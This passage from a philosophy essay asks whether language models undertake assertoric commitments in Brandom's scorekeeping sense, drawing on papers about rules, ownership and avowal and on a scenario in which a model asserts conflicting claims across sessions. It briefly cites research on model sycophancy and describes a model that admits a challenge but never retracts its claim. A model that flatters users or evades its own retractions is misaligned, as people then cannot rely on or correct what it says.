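The requirement follows from Brandom's account of understanding. To understand an utterance, according to Brandom, is to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it. A scorekeeper relies on the same knowledge. Brandom often contrasts a speaker with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as a person, but it isn't claiming anything, because it can't tell that a red thing is colored or that it isn't green. A speaker who couldn't keep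 score at all would be in the same position, and it would make no sense to hold her to her words.

The argument requires a speaker to be able to keep score, but she need not have every claim she has made in mind or have a word for commitment. Children complain, "You said I could go first!" long before they can define a promise. A language model might well be able to keep score too, since current models can list what follows from p and what conflicts with it, perhaps more completely than Ada could. Anyone who wants to exclude models from the practice of giving and asking for reasons has to explain why this ability isn't enough.

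### Arguments for leaving models out

*Asymmetric Communication* answers with a "positional" test rather than a test of ability. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must have a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction her, and where she bears the consequences of losing her entitlement. No benchmark could show that a model has such a place. The paper argues that in conversations with models, only the person enforces correctness, only people are accountable, and an output has no standing until somebody takes it up. On this view, a model's answer can be wrong without being the model's mistake, because the model undertook no commitment.

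The claim that only the person enforces correctness doesn't fit many real chats. If Ada says that Turin is east of Milan, the model will usually correct her. The paper could reply that the correction counts only because Ada accepts it. But a person's correction also has no effect if everybody ignores it, and nobody concludes that that person isn't playing. The claim about standing restates the attitude view for machines only, and the unread log is a problem for both.

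If a positional test means that no ability can put a model in the game, it also means that a model isn't kept out by lacking one, and people might let it in by changing how they treat it. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could do this and denies only that a model could get there by becoming more capable. Companies are a precedent, since they can owe money because of the law, not because they became more intelligent. But a company has employees who keep its accounts and answer its letters, so the precedent supports giving a position to the model together with the people who run it, not to Ada's session alone.

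Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that language models conform to rules without following them. A toddler who pushes a bishop diagonally across a chessboard likewise conforms to the rule for bishops but isn't following it. Brandom calls the mistake of explaining rules entirely by regularities in behavior "regularism", because it leaves no difference between what people do and what they ought to do. On Sambrotta's view, children learn to talk among people who correct them and hold them answerable for what they say, whereas training teaches a model which words tend to follow which. Sambrotta therefore calls a model's outputs simulated assertions, or "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although no speaker has undertaken a commitment.

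Sambrotta also rejects the comparison between chatbots and toddlers as "proto-asserters", arguing that a model responds to statistical norms and hasn't partly grasped the norms of inference. Here Sambrotta infers too quickly what a model is doing from how it works. A description of a toddler's brain as a network of electrical signals wouldn't mention norms of inference either. If following a rule depends on having a place in a practice, as Sambrotta holds, then the mechanism can't settle whether the toddler or the model is following one. The point about correction is stronger, because people who tell a child that she is wrong expect her to correct the mistake.

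Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, find more of Brandom's practice in training than Sambrotta does. Developers often have people choose the better of two replies and then adjust the model to produce more like it. Arai and Tsugawa regard negative feedback of this kind as a form of the sanctioning Brandom describes. But a rater who picks the better reply only ranks the two, and doesn't expect the model to defend or retract the other.

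Arai and Tsugawa mainly argue that Brandom's theory suits the way models produce meaning. Other theories explain meaning by what speakers intend, or by how sentences correspond to the world. A model trained only on text depends on people for its connection to the world. For example, if developers replaced every "Apples are red" in its training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", it would probably say that apples are rainbow-colored. Brandom explains meaning by how sentences follow from one another, so we can apply his theory to a model's sentences without settling whether the model has intentions.

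That supports Ada when she works out what p implies. It doesn't show that the model undertook p, because an encyclopedia's sentences also have implications, and the encyclopedia hasn't undertaken anything. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models are rational users of concepts, but they suggest that when a model outputs "P is true", it indicates an internal state of commitment to P within the ongoing discourse. For Brandom, though, a commitment is a social status, not an internal state. And a commitment that belonged only to the ongoing discourse would have ended when Ada closed the chat.

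Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that the answer depends on the theory of language. The philosopher Paul Grice held that a speaker means something by intending her audience to respond partly because they recognize that intention. On that theory, a model without intentions means nothing by its words. On a pragmatist theory, which starts from what people do with language, the model takes part in conversation by responding to what others say and adjusting when they correct it. Leighton thinks asking in what sense and for what purposes a model takes part is more useful than asking whether it "really" speaks.

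Leighton argues that models are sensitive to norms but not responsible to them, meaning that they track norms and adjust their output but don't recognize themselves as bound. If a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney, it apologizes and corrects itself, but after a reset it might say Sydney again. Today's leading models would rarely get this question wrong, but they still make mistakes on harder ones. Memory wouldn't change Leighton's verdict, because "retrieval is not ownership." To own its earlier reasoning, a system would have to identify that reasoning as its own, treat it as binding on what it says later, and take responsibility for resolving conflicts by defending, revising or retracting.

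Leighton calls the outputs "commitment-apt", meaning they can function as commitments in a conversation, but assigns the commitments to the people who develop, deploy and use the system. This works better for an airline's refund policy than for p. Perhaps nobody at the company believes p, and Ada was asking a question, so the commitment may not belong to any person. The three requirements for ownership are more useful because people can check how far a model meets them.

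### Claude under challenge

Muhammad (2026) did something close to this with a single answer in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and that AI companions could give isolated people "genuine comfort", though they carried risks such as dependency. It concluded that a ban would be disproportionate and recommended regulation.

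Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider its answer using harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model called these concerns serious but kept its conclusion, pointing out that governments regulate social media and dating apps rather than ban them. Muhammad objects that if companies exploit lonely people for profit, their users' choices aren't as free as the first answer assumed. The comparison with dating apps also doesn't explain why this kind of exploitation should be regulated rather than banned.

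The last prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model acknowledged that this would contradict its claim about benefits, and said a ban would be easier to defend if the harms were severe and widespread. But it never itself asserted that the claim about comfort was false. According to Muhammad, it described what a revision would involve without fully making one. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools people use when they give and ask for reasons, but are not yet clear cases of a model taking part in that practice.

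The test covers one exchange with a model that newer ones have surpassed. Its last step is also less damaging than it looks, because asking someone to suppose that certain studies exist gives her no evidence. A careful person would also answer, "If that's what they show, I was wrong." Muhammad replies that the model's caution let it describe the defeat of its claim without accepting the claim that defeated it, and that this is the problem rather than caution itself. A real study would make a fairer test. In any case, under Brandom's rules, a speaker who fails to withdraw a claim she can't defend is still in the game.

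Muhammad also considers the objection that people hedge and forget in the same way, and replies that these are lapses, which the practice people take part in can repair. Others can remind a person of what she said, and if she revises it, the revision binds her from then on. With Claude, the readers supply most of the continuity. If this is right, even a perfect answer to the last prompt would not have been enough, because nothing would have held the model to it in the next conversation.

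### Keeping score within a session

Suppose Ada agrees early in Monday's conversation that Mrs. Lind has a right to know her diagnosis. Half an hour later, she says that Dr. Okafor had better tell Mrs. Lind the scan is clear. A current model will often point out the conflict. To do so, it has to find Ada's earlier claim in the transcript, work out what follows from it, and object to the new one, which is what a scorekeeper does. Unlike a baseball scoring app, which applies rules to a game it doesn't play, the model also makes claims of its own in the conversation, and Ada can object to them under the same rules.

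Some small models lose track of their commitments even within a single conversation, as the tests with canceled promises showed. But people lose track of theirs too, and a speaker can make such mistakes and still be keeping score.

The model may also get its own side of the score wrong, because it reads its own lines much as it reads Ada's. It can identify its claims only by the labels in the transcript, and perhaps by their style, so it may defend a reply that a developer wrote for it. *Asymmetric Communication* cites research in which models showed some ability to recognize text they had written, although the results depended on the wording of the prompt. People can also be fooled into thinking they made remarks they never made, but hardly about everything they said in the past half hour.

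Within a session, then, the model meets two of Leighton's requirements fairly well. It often treats its earlier claims as limits on what it can say next, and it can resolve a conflict when someone points one out. It does worse at identifying the claims as its own. Leighton would say that even a perfect performance would show only sensitivity to norms, because the model has no self-conscious relation to what it says. But Brandom doesn't require a scorekeeper to have a special kind of consciousness. Sambrotta mentions recent proposals that a system could use concepts without being conscious, and objects that models lack accountability as well as awareness. Within the session, though, Ada can demand reasons from the model and stop relying on a claim it can't defend. On a practical understanding of scorekeeping, there is a good case that the model keeps score until she closes the chat.

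### What has to carry over

A stateless model keeps no score for anybody between sessions. How much this matters depends on what the rule of reciprocity requires. If it required speakers to keep a running score of all their commitments, no human could meet it. A more reasonable rule would require a speaker to be able to keep score in general, and to take up the score for a particular claim when somebody shows it to her.

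Someone who plays chess by mail may have forty games in progress and remember nothing about a particular one. When her opponent's next move arrives, she sets up the position from her notes, looks for threats and chooses a move. It is still her game, and forgetting why she made a move doesn't entitle her to take it back.

But besides being able to play the game, she needs her notes, the postcard has to reach her, and someone has to record her reply. The auditor can give the model its notes and present the challenge by pasting in Monday's transcript. Recording the reply is harder, because the model may withdraw p in the auditor's session and assert it again in the next. Muhammad is right that a revision has to hold from then on, but someone other than the speaker can make it hold. For example, a board's decision applies to directors who missed the meeting, because somebody took minutes and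 the company's rules make the minutes binding.

Ada can hold the model to what it said on Monday, but not the other way around. If she claims on Tuesday that she has always favored deceiving patients, the model has no grounds to object. Memory features mostly save notes about the user, so a model with memory switched on may be better able to keep Ada's score than its own. Developers could correct this by also storing the model's avowals and including them in any session where they matter.

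### Making up one's mind

Agentialists would say that even perfect scorekeeping leaves out what gives an avowal its authority. When Ada says what she believes about doctors, people normally take her word for it. Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that she has this authority because she makes up her own mind, so the answer is hers to give and to go on defending.

Moran describes a woman in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, on good evidence, that she feels somebody betrayed her. When she asks herself whether that person did betray her, she thinks not, or can't decide. She can report the attitude as her analyst might, but she can't avow it. If the model reads Monday's transcript and answers, "Apparently I believe p," it makes the same kind of report. To avow p on Tuesday, it has to consider the question about doctors and again conclude that p.

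Memory wouldn't solve this problem even for a person. Moran borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. Back at the tables, he remembers his resolution, but to stop he also has to stand by it now. Agentialists therefore have to argue that the model never makes up its mind, or never does so for longer than a session. They can't argue only from its having forgotten p, because remembering p wouldn't have been enough.

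The claim about sessions is plausible. A person who has made up her mind treats the question as closed until she has a reason to reopen it. In Ben's session, the model had no closed question to reopen, so it took up the question as new and answered r, that deceiving a frightened patient is sometimes right. If the model had weighed the question anew in each of a thousand sessions, it would have made a thousand separate decisions, even if it had decided on p every time.

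Brandom also thinks that a speaker exercises authority in making a claim. But on his account, other people can hold her to the claim afterward whether or not she still stands by it. If the gambler told his wife about his resolution and then sits down to play, she can say that he has broken it and doesn't have to conclude that it no longer exists. Similarly, the auditor can hold the model to p if Monday's session had enough authority to undertake that commitment, even though Tuesday's session has to decide for itself whether to keep defending p.

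The philosopher Victoria McGeer holds that what people say about their own minds tends to be true partly because they then act to make it true. A man who says he isn't jealous of his brother has given himself something to live up to, so he makes an effort to congratulate his brother and stops himself when he starts to sneer. If he fails too often, his family will stop believing what he says about himself.

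This is harder for a stateless model than what Moran asks, because a speaker can't deliberately live up to words she has no access to. Within a session, the model has access to its earlier words, and the sycophancy results of Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this access can make a difference. Across sessions, the developer has to ensure that the model lives up to its words, for example by training it so that later answers agree with earlier ones. The developer then deserves most of the credit, as a mother does when she makes sure that her son writes the thank-you letters he promised.

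Some people sincerely avow one thing and do another. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagines a woman who judges, for good reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, although her hiring decisions show that she doesn't believe it. She is mistaken about herself if her avowal is a report, but if it is a commitment, she is failing to live up to it, and an applicant she turned down can quote it to her. Once somebody points out the mismatch, she can read next year's applications differently. The models that Kocielnik and colleagues tested for implicit bias showed a similar mismatch, but a model session can change only what it does before it ends.

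### A commitment in the eyes of others

Even if the critics are right that the model has no commitments of its own, Ada's card could still list what people may properly hold the model to. On this middle position, p is a commitment only from other people's point of view.

The idea of derivative status makes some room in Brandom's account for Ada to properly attribute a commitment that the model hasn't undertaken. Without it, the model would seem to have undertaken anything she may properly attribute to it, because for Brandom, undertaking a commitment means making it appropriate for others to attribute it. With derivative status, Ada's attribution would be appropriate because it helps people keep track of what the product tells them and whether they can rely on it, not because the model has a place among them. She could still be wrong. For example, the forged transcript about informing the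 family wouldn't justify adding anything to her card, because the model never produced that sentence.

This would still let Ada and the auditor do a good deal. If one article in an encyclopedia dates a battle to 1476 and another to 1477, a reader may say that the encyclopedia contradicts itself, stop relying on either date, and write to the editors, who ought to correct the mistake. Ada and the auditor may likewise work out what p implies, object that it conflicts with r, and refuse to cite the model for either. They may also publish the conflict and ask the company what it intends to do about it.

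Unlike the reader of an encyclopedia, they can ask the model about the conflict and get an answer. If it gives a good argument for p, Ada can use the argument whether or not anyone on the other side is committed to p. If it withdraws p, she has a reason to reconsider p, and the company has a reason to check what the model tells people in other sessions.

However, Ada could no longer complain that the model had gone back on its word to her, or suppose that it would try to act on p when nobody was checking. A promise would be more serious. Someone waiting for a reminder to take her medicine needs it, and she won't get it if she is the only one who treats the model as having promised. The company would have to make sure the reminder went out or stop its product from offering one.

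On the middle position, the model's forgetting can't end its commitment to p, because the commitment never depended on anything the model kept. But this is because the model contributes so little to the commitment, and saying that it is still committed to p on Tuesday would be rather like saying that the encyclopedia still dates the battle to 1476.
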